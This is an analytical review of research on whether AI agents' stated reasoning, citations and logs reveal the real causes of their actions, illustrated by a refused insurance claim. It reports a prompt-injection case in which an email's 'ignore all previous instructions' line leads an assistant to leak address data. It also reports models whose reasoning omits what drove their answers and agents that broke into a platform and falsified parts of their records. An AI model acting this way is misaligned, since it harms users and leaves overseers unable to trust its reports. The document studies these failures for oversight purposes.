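The researchers flagged a pair only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors fitted a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 percent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had the lowest, at 0.04 percent (two pairs). Companies have since replaced these models. The strict criteria make the rates conservative, but when the researchers collected more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, about a quarter of the flagged pairs no longer qualified.

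Another possible explanation is that reversing a question leads a model to recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they detected some of the bias in the models' internal activations before the reasoning began.

Passing this test proves little, as the researchers acknowledge. The insurer could ask the agent whether the damage was gradual and, separately, whether it was sudden. An agent that distrusts people with earlier claims might answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second every time. Its answers would be consistent, but it would never mention the earlier claims.

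### Whether incomplete reasoning is still useful

One reply to these results is that a monitor needs only enough clues to notice a problem, not complete reasoning. Young attributes this view to METR, a group that evaluates AI models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds the condition that the model must need the reasoning to do the task, citing evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful in that case. An agent may have to write down its plan for a fraud with twelve dependent steps, but it can be slightly more inclined to refuse people with earlier claims without writing anything.

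Gema and colleagues measured how much the reasoning helps detect the simpler kind of influence. They asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to rate how far each answer was tailored to a preference. It rated an answer that had followed the preference above one that had not about 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random ranking. Most of this accuracy came from the question and the answer. Seeing the reasoning added 1 to 2 percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool. For a weaker rater, GPT-4o-mini, the reasoning added 2 to 3 points in both settings.

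*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the Anthropic study as concluding that monitoring reasoning can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out. This seems right. If the agent's reasoning mentions the homeowner's earlier claims, the insurer has a strong reason to reopen the file, but the lack of any mention is little evidence that the claims played no part in the decision.

### What several models can explain

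Comparing several models doesn't avoid these problems, because neither agreement nor disagreement shows why any of them answered as it did. The consolidating model's rationale is also a model's output, so the same tests apply to it. If it says it chose an answer because two of the three drafts agreed, a tester could swap the names on the drafts. If the final answer then follows the draft labelled "OpenAI" instead of the majority, the stated reason was not the real one. The tester could also add "a senior clinician has confirmed this" to the minority draft and, if the model switches to that draft's answer, check whether its rationale mentions the clinician.

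There is some evidence that models asked to convey other texts alter them for reasons of their own. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay true to a source when asked to do so. With what the paper calls opposing sources, Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1 percent of its reasoning texts that the source was misinformation, then gave an output that departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning this in its reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3 percent of its reasoning texts classed as faithful. A consolidating model has a similar task, so a reader should compare its output with the drafts even if its rationale sounds sensible.

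### Reports tied to the trace

Instead of asking the agent to explain itself, a designer can compile an explanation from the record. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, all at Sapienza University of Rome, present a framework that ties each finding to a place in the trace:

1. Software converts the trace into a standard sequence of actions and observations.
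2. The framework divides the user's goal into separate requirements, such as "find the year the bridge opened".
3. At each step, an LLM proposes whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and whether the trace contains evidence for it. Every positive finding needs a pointer to an action or observation.
4. Fixed code discards findings whose pointers are missing or lead to the wrong kind of entry.
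5. Code then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and assigns a label. For example, "ungrounded" means that the agent treated a requirement as settled without evidence.
6. Another LLM call turns this structured report into prose and may refer only to what the report contains.

The researchers applied the framework to 548 traces of agents answering questions. For 32 of these, a human annotator also filled in the structured report. The framework's reports matched 81.6 percent of the annotator's entries, compared with 6.1 percent when the same LLM filled in the whole report at once. Any discrepancy made an entry wrong. The framework's match rate was lower, at 64.4 percent, on traces from an existing dataset that contained mostly the agent's own reasoning and no explicit calls to external tools.

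People also preferred the framework's prose explanations to those the LLM wrote directly from the trace. They rated the framework's higher overall in 22 of 26 comparisons, with four ties. They judged all of the framework's explanations at least partly true to the trace, but rejected 46 percent of the direct ones as unfaithful. An LLM judge compared another 416 pairs and rated the framework's explanation higher in 206, the two equal in 209, and the direct explanation higher in one.

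The LLM judge was too lenient to replace people. Of the 33 explanations that people rated poorly overall, it rated only 11 poorly. It did much better at spotting unfaithful explanations when it could compare them with the framework's structured report, catching 14 of the 16 that people had identified.

Direct prompting also failed to produce an explanation for 99 of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts, while the framework always produced one. The longest traces exceeded the input limit of the researchers' free Gemini plan, which may explain some of these failures.

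The pointers make invented events easier to catch. In the consensus system's radio example, a pointer to Qwen's draft would have led the reader directly to the word that the reasoning agent dropped.

But a pointer shows only that something is in the trace, not that it influenced the action. The framework counts the agent's own reflections as internal evidence. If the insurer's agent writes "the stains indicate gradual damage" and then proposes a refusal, the framework can label the finding "self grounded", which it treats as consistent with the evidence. The report would then match the trace completely, but it would give a wrong reason, and cite the trace for it, if the earlier claims had caused the refusal.

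The trace can't show what the agent would have done without the earlier claims. To learn that, someone has to rerun the agent without those claims or estimate their effect another way. Vineis and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework can't explain anything the system failed to log.

### Tracing an action to parts of its context

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, estimate which parts of an agent's history made an action more likely. Their method first replays the history one item at a time. After each item, it computes the probability that the model would take the action it eventually took. The score for item i is the gain

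gᵢ = log p(action | items 1 to i) − log p(action | items 1 to i − 1)

Suppose the probability of the insurer's refusal is 10 percent after the claim form and photographs, then rises to 20 percent after the plumber's report and 80 percent after the list of earlier claims. The plumber's report scores log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 and the earlier claims score log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the method would point to the earlier claims even if the agent's reasoning never mentioned them.

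The method then scores each sentence in the most influential items by adding two quantities. The first is how much the action's log probability falls when the sentence is removed. The second is the action's log probability given only that sentence, minus its log probability given the full history. A high total suggests that the sentence was both necessary and nearly sufficient for the action.

Qian and colleagues tested this on eight agent histories they built with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, the user asks an assistant to read an email about a project. The email contains an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and send the user's Amazon address data to an outsider, and the assistant complies. The method gave its highest scores to the email and, within it, to that instruction.

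For the whole set, five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely caused each action, and the researchers kept only the sentences all five had marked. The method's top sentence was one of these 94 percent of the time. Two simpler methods based on removing text scored 81 percent.

These results are promising, but they measure agreement with people's guesses about the cause. If a model acted for a reason that no person would suspect, a correct method would score lower for finding it. Planting a known cause, as the hint tests do, would be a better check. The replay also favours whatever comes first. If two documents contain the same damaging fact, the first gets most of the credit because the second adds little.

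### Whether cited sources produced the answer

Many systems retrieve passages, give them to a model and have it cite them in its answer. Readers take a citation to mean that the passage led to the statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. Otherwise, the model may have answered from what it learned in training and then attached a passage that fitted.

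In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models used the retrieved passages to answer questions. They picked a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had apparently relied on memory.

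Six open-weight models with 0.5 to 14.8 billion parameters each answered 800 questions. Among the cases where the test was conclusive, the share of answers that relied on memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four largest models, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory had citations, about the same share as answers from the passages. Readers therefore couldn't tell the two apart by looking for a missing citation.

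The rates depend on how far the new date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 4.6 percent when the date moved by 2 to 5 years to 16.3 percent when it moved by 120 to 200. This suggests that the model sometimes read the passage and rejected an implausible date, rather than ignoring the passage. The largest Qwen model did this explicitly in about a quarter of its records, giving both the date in the passage and the one it had learned in training, and writing that the source seemed wrong.

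Many systems check citations by asking whether the passage supports the statement. Abbas and colleagues found that such checks did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. They attribute this to the structure of the problem, since a model answering from memory will choose a passage that agrees with its answer. This explains ordinary use well, because a true statement and a true passage will match wherever the statement came from. It doesn't explain this experiment, in which the passages gave a different date from the answer. A competent checker should have noticed that, so the checkers' weakness must be part of the reason.

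The best signal compared the model's probabilities for the value with and without the passages. On average, it ranked an answer from memory above one from the passages 79 percent of the time. But answers from memory are rare, and at best 45 percent of the answers it flagged came from memory. The signal mostly detects whether the model could answer without the passages, and models often take the answer from a passage even when they could.

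Removing a passage to see whether the answer becomes less likely worked less well, averaging 54 to 67 percent depending on the model. The answer can stay likely after a passage is removed because another passage, or the model's memory, can supply the same value. Qian and colleagues' sentence scores rely partly on removal, so they may have the same weakness.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes experiments in which the researchers planted words from a model's answer in another passage. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers copied four words of this answer into a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the article about Ledger was still available.

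Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the doctored passage in 145 of 1,123 cases, or 13 percent. On a fourth set, based on web pages, it moved in 2.9 percent of cases. Three models further trained to search and answer correctly were no better overall, which makes sense because their training rewarded correct answers, not honest citations.

The experiment shows that adding a few matching words to an otherwise irrelevant passage can move a citation to it. Khan and Bhuyan infer that a citation that moves was never evidence of where the answer came from. This inference is too strong, because the altered passage contained part of the answer, so the model may have used it the second time.

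The insurer could run a simple version of the Abbas test on its own agent by deleting the seepage exclusion from the copy of the policy that the agent retrieves, then submitting the kitchen claim again. If the agent still refuses the claim and cites the policy, it is relying on what it learned in training about typical policies, not on this homeowner's policy. Unlike the methods that compare probabilities, this test also works with closed models that don't provide them.

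### When the program is the reason

These tests are unnecessary when ordinary code, such as a policy gate, computes a result from recorded inputs, because the code itself is the reason for the result.

Designers can extend this to some of a model's work. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program, for example in Python, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. As with PolicyGuard, the explanation is faithful only from the translation onwards, and the method doesn't suit questions too open-ended to express as a program.

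The consensus system could use the same idea for its last step. If code took the majority grade for each tooth, "the final grade is 2 because two of the three models gave a 2" would be true in every run.

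## Tests of whether records show what happened and who was responsible

When the homeowner complains about the refused claim, an investigator must rely on what the insurer's system recorded. Nian and colleagues list five things a record must establish before an auditor can defend a verdict. The table applies them to the kitchen claim.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | What the insurer's record needs |
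|---|---|---|
| Actions | What did the system do? | Every tool call, with its inputs and result |
| Context | In what circumstances? | Retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers |
| Policy verdict | Did it follow the rules? | Every fact the rules refer to, such as the time of approval |
| Responsibility | Who and what took part? | The chain from the letter back to whoever started the task |
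| Integrity | Can an outsider trust the record? | Protection against undetected changes |

A record can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls and an auditor needs four facts about each: the tool, its inputs, its result and who authorised it. A log that lists only the name of the tool used in each call covers 100 percent of the actions but contains 25 percent of the facts. Nian and colleagues therefore measure coverage and detail separately. They also measure context separately, because a log that misses one phase in ten may have lost one step or a thousand.

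They count a system as auditable if it meets a minimum on each of five dimensions, but they give no guidance on where to set the minimums. They also haven't measured all five dimensions on a single deployed system.

### How one missing field blocks a verdict

Suppose the company in Nian and colleagues' example requires a person to approve any email the agent sends after querying customer records. If the log has no field for approvals, the verdict is "undecidable", however many entries the log contains. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third verdict alongside "complied" and "violated".

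Their proof wrongly assumes that an auditor always needs every field a rule mentions to decide whether the rule was followed. Suppose the rule also forbids sending customer data outside the company. If the log shows an outside address, the auditor can establish a violation without knowing about the approval. An auditor who can't confirm compliance because a field is missing may therefore still be able to find a violation.

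Adding the field solves only part of the problem, because an empty field could mean either that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may have to mark the start and end of each phase. An entry recording that the approval step opened at 10:03 and closed at 10:04 without a decision would show that nobody approved the email.

### A log that reveals editing

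An auditor also needs to know that nobody changed the record afterwards. The weakest protection is append-only storage, which allows entries to be added but not deleted or reordered. It works only if nobody can bypass the storage software.

A hash-chained log adds a mathematical check. A hash function turns any text into a short string, called its hash. Changing one character of the text gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

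| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, agent proposes refusal for "gradual seepage" | h₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | 10:03, gate holds the refusal for approval | h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁) |
| 3 | 11:40, claims handler approves the refusal | h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂) |

Suppose an employee later changes the ground in entry 1 to "late notification". The entry no longer matches h₁. If the employee replaces h₁, h₂ no longer matches, and if they replace h₂, h₃ no longer matches. An employee who can edit the whole log could recompute all three hashes, so the system also signs h₃ with a secret key. Signing the altered chain would require that key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

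Nian and colleagues put signed logs at the top of their scale because outsiders can verify them without relying on the original system. However, if the insurer holds the secret key, it can rewrite the log and sign it again. It can also delete entry 3, since entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. To rule out both changes, somebody outside the company needs a copy of h₃ from the day of the decision.

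Even that copy can't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the agent misread the plumber's report, the chain preserves the misreading. The copy also can't prove that the log is complete. If a manager told the handler by telephone to refuse all seepage claims, no hash would reveal the call. Nian and colleagues add that signing an old log protects it only against later changes, because someone may already have changed it.

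These protections are practical, since the Aegis firewall already keeps signed, hash-chained records of tool calls. But Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

### Recording who approved the system

A log of one run can show that the insurer used version 7 of its agent, but usually not who decided that version 7 was ready. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a record of a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. They log approvals, waivers (decisions to set a requirement aside) and attestations (formal statements that something is true) as separate entries, with their reasons and scope.

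In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which version was running, which prompts and settings it used, who approved the release and whether anyone made an emergency change. Today these facts are often scattered across software logs, configuration files and emails. In the proposed design, small programs send events from each of these sources to an append-only store, which auditors can search. Shared identifiers let the bank link its entries to those of the company that supplied the model.

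This could help the homeowner too. Suppose the insurer's head of claims waived a test on photographs with old stains so that version 7 could launch on time. The waiver would not appear in the log of the kitchen claim, but it might be the most important fact in the investigation.

Ojewale and colleagues provide working software, but they only illustrate its use with scenarios and do not measure how often investigators with such a trail reach the right answer. Nian and colleagues point out that the trail records events such as the start of fine-tuning and the completion of a deployment, but not an agent's tool calls or retries. An insurer would need both kinds of record, linked by the version number.

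### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers can test a record by giving someone only the log of a failed run and asking what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large test of this kind, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required web searches and files.

The task is to name the agent responsible for a failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to the correction. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one.

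Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5 percent, while reading step by step was best for identifying the mistaken step, with 14.2 percent. The step result was barely better than random guessing, which would have averaged about 12 percent for steps and 21 percent for agents.

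The methods were more useful when their results were combined across many logs. For Magentic-One, the only hand-designed system in the test, each method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. An operator could use this to decide which component to repair first, but it doesn't help a homeowner who wants to know about one claim.

The correct answers behind these percentages are also uncertain. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures from the logs, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels before they discussed them. Proving that an error was decisive would require correcting it and rerunning the system. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that a model judging from a log only approximates this test.

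### Thin records or weak methods

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a record with little detail and a weak method of reading it produce the same low score. To tell which is the cause, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the contents of a log affect whether failures can be attributed. They argue that Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received, so at least 21 percent of the failures cannot be attributed reliably. They collected 220 new failures with the full inputs, prompts and descriptions of each system. Given these and the correct answer to the original task, their best trace-reading method identified the responsible agent 65.9 percent of the time and the faulty step 30.3 percent of the time. Without the inputs and descriptions, the same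 method dropped to about 54 and 17 percent.

The 76 percent gain the paper reports in finding the step is relative to the lower score, and the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. That is still a large benefit from information that a system can simply store. In the kitchen case, a log of outputs would show that the second model agreed with the refusal, but only its inputs would show whether it had received the plumber's report.

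Chen, Wang and colleagues also let their method rerun the system from steps it had flagged as possible errors and test changes. This raised the step score only to 33.3 percent, perhaps because the method reran only the flagged steps. Early errors were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, their method located 52 percent of errors in the last third of the run but only 8 percent of those in the first third. An early planning mistake may cause no visible trouble until much later, when another agent seems to be at fault.

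*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) varies the method instead, using Jev, one of the decision models from the earlier comparison of judges. Jev first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then examines up to two of these handovers per step and classifies how the receiving agent used the information, for example whether it misread a correct source or passed on an existing error. Finally, it chooses the decisive step from the whole log with these findings added.

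In one failure, the error occurred at the handover between two steps. A program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent read the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and this mistake reached the final answer. A map of which step used which output would connect the two steps but would not show which one was wrong.

The table compares results from all three studies when the method had no access to the correct answer to the original task, which is the more realistic condition for a disputed claim. For Zhang, Yin and colleagues, it gives the best method's result in each column.

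| Failures and method | Agent found | Step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated systems, GPT-4o | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One, GPT-4o | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Full traces, reading only | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Full traces, with reruns | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| Who&When, generated systems, Jev with handover checks | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One, Jev with handover checks | 58.6% | 31.0% |
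| Planted errors in Magentic-One, Jev with handover checks | 84.0% | 80.9% |

Most of the improvement on Who&When came from changing the model. When Jev read the whole log, it found the faulty step in 50.0 percent of failures in the generated systems and 24.1 percent in Magentic-One. GPT-4o found it in 13.5 and 3.5 percent using the same method. Checking the handovers added only 4 and 7 points. The benchmark had been public for over a year, so Jev's training data may also have included some of its labels.

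The results on planted errors are the least representative, because a mistake that researchers insert may stand out more than one that arises naturally. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the benchmark's records also showed which step the researchers had altered. Guo and colleagues removed this information before testing, but anyone who overlooked it could report a misleadingly high score.

The findings about individual handovers are also poor grounds for blame. In the natural failures, when Jev flagged an agent as having introduced an error, that agent's step was the decisive one only 11.9 percent of the time. An engineer could reasonably start an investigation from such a finding, but an auditor would need more evidence to assign responsibility.

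### Trace-based diagnosis and feature attribution

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of explaining failures. Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a model's prediction, while trace-based diagnosis checks the record of a run for broken rules.

For the diagnosis, GPT-5 checked 50 traces from an airline customer-service agent against six rules, without access to the runs' outcomes. It flagged the agent for losing track of the state of its task in 52.6 percent of failed runs and 19.4 percent of successful ones. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 and 6 of 31 runs, but elsewhere the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes. The gap between failed and successful runs was the largest of the six measured, and the sample was small, so chance may account for some of it.

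A broken rule is not necessarily the cause of a failure. GPT-5 found incorrect tool calls more often in successful runs (45.2 percent) than in failed ones (31.6 percent), perhaps because agents that attempt more also make more recoverable mistakes.

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that feature attribution can't reliably diagnose failures in individual runs, but they did not apply it to the agent. They used GPT-5's verdicts on the six rules as inputs to a small statistical model that predicted success, then applied feature attribution to that model. This could only rank the rules by importance, because the inputs contained no individual steps. Qian and colleagues' method, which scores the items and sentences in an agent's own history, is a fairer example of what attribution can do.

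### When only the final text survives

Sometimes the investigator has no log. A company may paste a report by several agents into an email without any record of which agent wrote which part. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) prepare for this in *When Only the Final Text Survives* by giving each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. Readers don't see the pattern, but an auditor with the keys can find where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

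Nian and colleagues report that in tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. It also recovered most of the order in which the agents contributed.

The score for identifying agents was much lower, at 21.5 to 24.5 percent, after the researchers removed all names from the text. Other methods scored 0 to 4.2 percent. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17 to 25 percent of the time, so the score is unimpressive if it measures simple accuracy. But the other methods scored far below chance, which suggests that the measure may be stricter.

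At best, the method shows which agent wrote a passage. In the kitchen case, it might establish that the second model wrote the paragraph about seepage. It can't show whether a handler approved the letter or which documents the model had read. It also works only if the insurer built the keys into its agents beforehand.

### Evidence from real systems

Nian and colleagues use a scan of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, as evidence about ordinary practice. An automated tool, Agent Audit, reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. In 64 percent of the findings, a function accepted input from the model without checking it.

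Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. They rightly call this a proxy, since a function that accepts dangerous input can still log every call in full. The count of findings is also uncertain, because only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it produced 680 findings and then classed 615 of them as probable false alarms. The same research group built Agent Audit, Aegis and the secret-key method, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

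The scan also covers the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Nian and colleagues report that two general-purpose code scanners found none of the known weaknesses in how developers had configured the protocol. A company that relies on its usual security checks could therefore overlook this part of an agent, where an auditor would look for evidence of tool calls.

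In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) concluded from the agents' messages and written reasoning that their main motive seemed to be learning how an evaluation scored them. The conclusion is tentative because the records omitted some activity, agents had falsified small parts of them, and METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

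### Faulty components and answerable people

In these benchmarks, the "responsible" agent is the component whose step caused the failure. This is causal responsibility, and even a perfect method for finding it would not establish accountability in Bovens's sense, because a model can't face consequences such as losing a licence or paying compensation.

Which step caused a failure also depends on how causal responsibility is defined. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assign it to the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed, while Chen, Wang and colleagues assign it to the step at which failure became inevitable. Under the second definition, a checker is responsible if it was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and missed it.

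In the kitchen case, the agent misread the evidence, the second model agreed, and the claims handler approved the refusal. Under the first definition, the agent is at fault, and under the second, the handler is, because the handler had the last chance to stop the letter. Both definitions are reasonable for debugging, because the insurer could improve either step. But if the insurer used the second definition to assign personal blame, a human approver at the end would be responsible for every error that got through, even when several components had failed first.

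Whether the handler should answer for the refusal depends on facts that a trace rarely contains. The trace could show the same approval whether the handler had an hour and ignored the plumber's report or had only five minutes per file because a manager had assigned 90 that day. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know the handler's workload and who set it. An audit trail like that of Ojewale and colleagues could include both, if the insurer treated staffing as one of the decisions it must record.

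## Studies of people who read explanations and approve outputs

Designers who add explanations and approval steps assume that people will use them to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. A common obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it independently. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military attributed this tendency to limited attention. People are especially likely to skip the check when they are under mental strain.

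Overall accuracy may not show whether reviewers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions and is right 75 percent of the time. A reviewer who accepts 70 percent of its answers at random, without reading them, will be right 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60 percent of the time. If the reviewer accepts 90 percent at random, accuracy rises to 70 percent, but the reviewer catches only 10 percent of the model's errors instead of 30 percent. A useful study has to report separately how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

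### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people in the US eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional LLM called Theta and could submit the same answer or the opposite one. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

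| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation came closest to producing appropriate reliance, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Participants accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

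Which display works best depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, showing explanations alongside sources would lead to more correct decisions than showing sources alone once the model was right more than about 57 percent of the time. An insurer whose agent is usually right could therefore see its overall accuracy rise after adding explanations, even though its handlers approved more of the agent's wrong refusals.

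Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People still accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions may have helped some people reject wrong answers, but with only three inconsistent explanations, differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

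Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When participants opened one, they rejected 37.0 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 24.2 percent when they didn't. Some of this difference may be because more careful people opened more sources. The study's links were real and mostly accurate, which a deployed system can't always guarantee.

Participants rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.5 out of 7 with an explanation and 2.8 with neither an explanation nor a source, although they made worse decisions with the explanation. This result is a reason to be cautious about the favourable ratings that Vineis and colleagues collected for their trace-based explanations. Those explanations may well improve decisions, but the ratings don't measure that.

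In interviews before the experiment, nine of 16 people assumed that ChatGPT's responses at least partly described how it had reached its answer. The hint experiments show that this assumption is unsafe.

### When several advisors disagree

In the consensus architecture, readers are supposed to learn something from how several models' drafts differ. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this with different LLMs, but two have tested something similar.

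In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people each judged 50 cases with advice from one, three or five AI advisors. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. The advisors were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of tests, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Each advisor was right in 70 percent of cases. Participants answered, read the advice, and then answered again.

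People with three advisors were about 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate than people with one on the income and dating tasks. On the reoffending task, the number of advisors made no significant difference. Five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task.

The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the answer given by at least two of the three advisors. It shows how often participants kept a right answer when the majority was wrong, and how often they switched to the right answer when the majority was right.

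| Task | Kept right answer, advisors unanimous | Kept right answer, advisors split | Switched to right answer, advisors unanimous | Switched to right answer, advisors split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting advisor made people less likely to follow the panel, whether its majority was right or wrong. They were much more likely to keep a right answer, but also less likely to give up a wrong one. With five advisors, a four-to-one split still improved people's accuracy, while a three-to-two split left it no better than before they read the advice.

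*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles the consensus design in another way, because some participants saw separate assessments as well as a final verdict. The 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, once from photographs, once from specifications such as mileage, and once from both. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and half of the participants also saw the other two. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined assessment was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the other two agreed.

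| | Separate assessments hidden | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed: accepted right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| They agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| They disagreed: accepted right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| They disagreed: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Visible agreement made people trust the advice more, even when it was wrong, while visible disagreement had almost no effect. The results for wrong advice come from only eight cars of each kind, so the percentages could differ with other cars.

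Participants reasonably treated agreement as evidence, since it often is. The researchers had deliberately made it uninformative and did not tell them. Agreement can also mean little in real systems, because models often make the same mistakes and users can't easily find out how often. In the kitchen case, learning that two models classified the damage as gradual may discourage the claims handler from opening the plumber's report, even though both models probably relied on the same remark about old stains.

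Disagreement affected people in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment but not in Mishra and colleagues', possibly because only the second experiment gave people a final verdict. They could accept or reject that verdict without weighing the votes themselves, so they could ignore a dissenter. If this is the reason, the consensus architecture has a problem, because its reasoning agent always supplies a verdict.

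### How people approve an agent's actions

Someone supervising an agent may have to approve dozens of actions a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurements. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its requests for permission. This doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Measuring carelessness requires knowing which commands people should reject.

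Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, a classifier that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

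Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The figures probably exaggerate how badly people review commands in their own work, because the testers used a test environment and had no files of their own to lose. The fall from 17 to 5 percent may also be partly because people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Still, 86 percent of the testers approved the command even though they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

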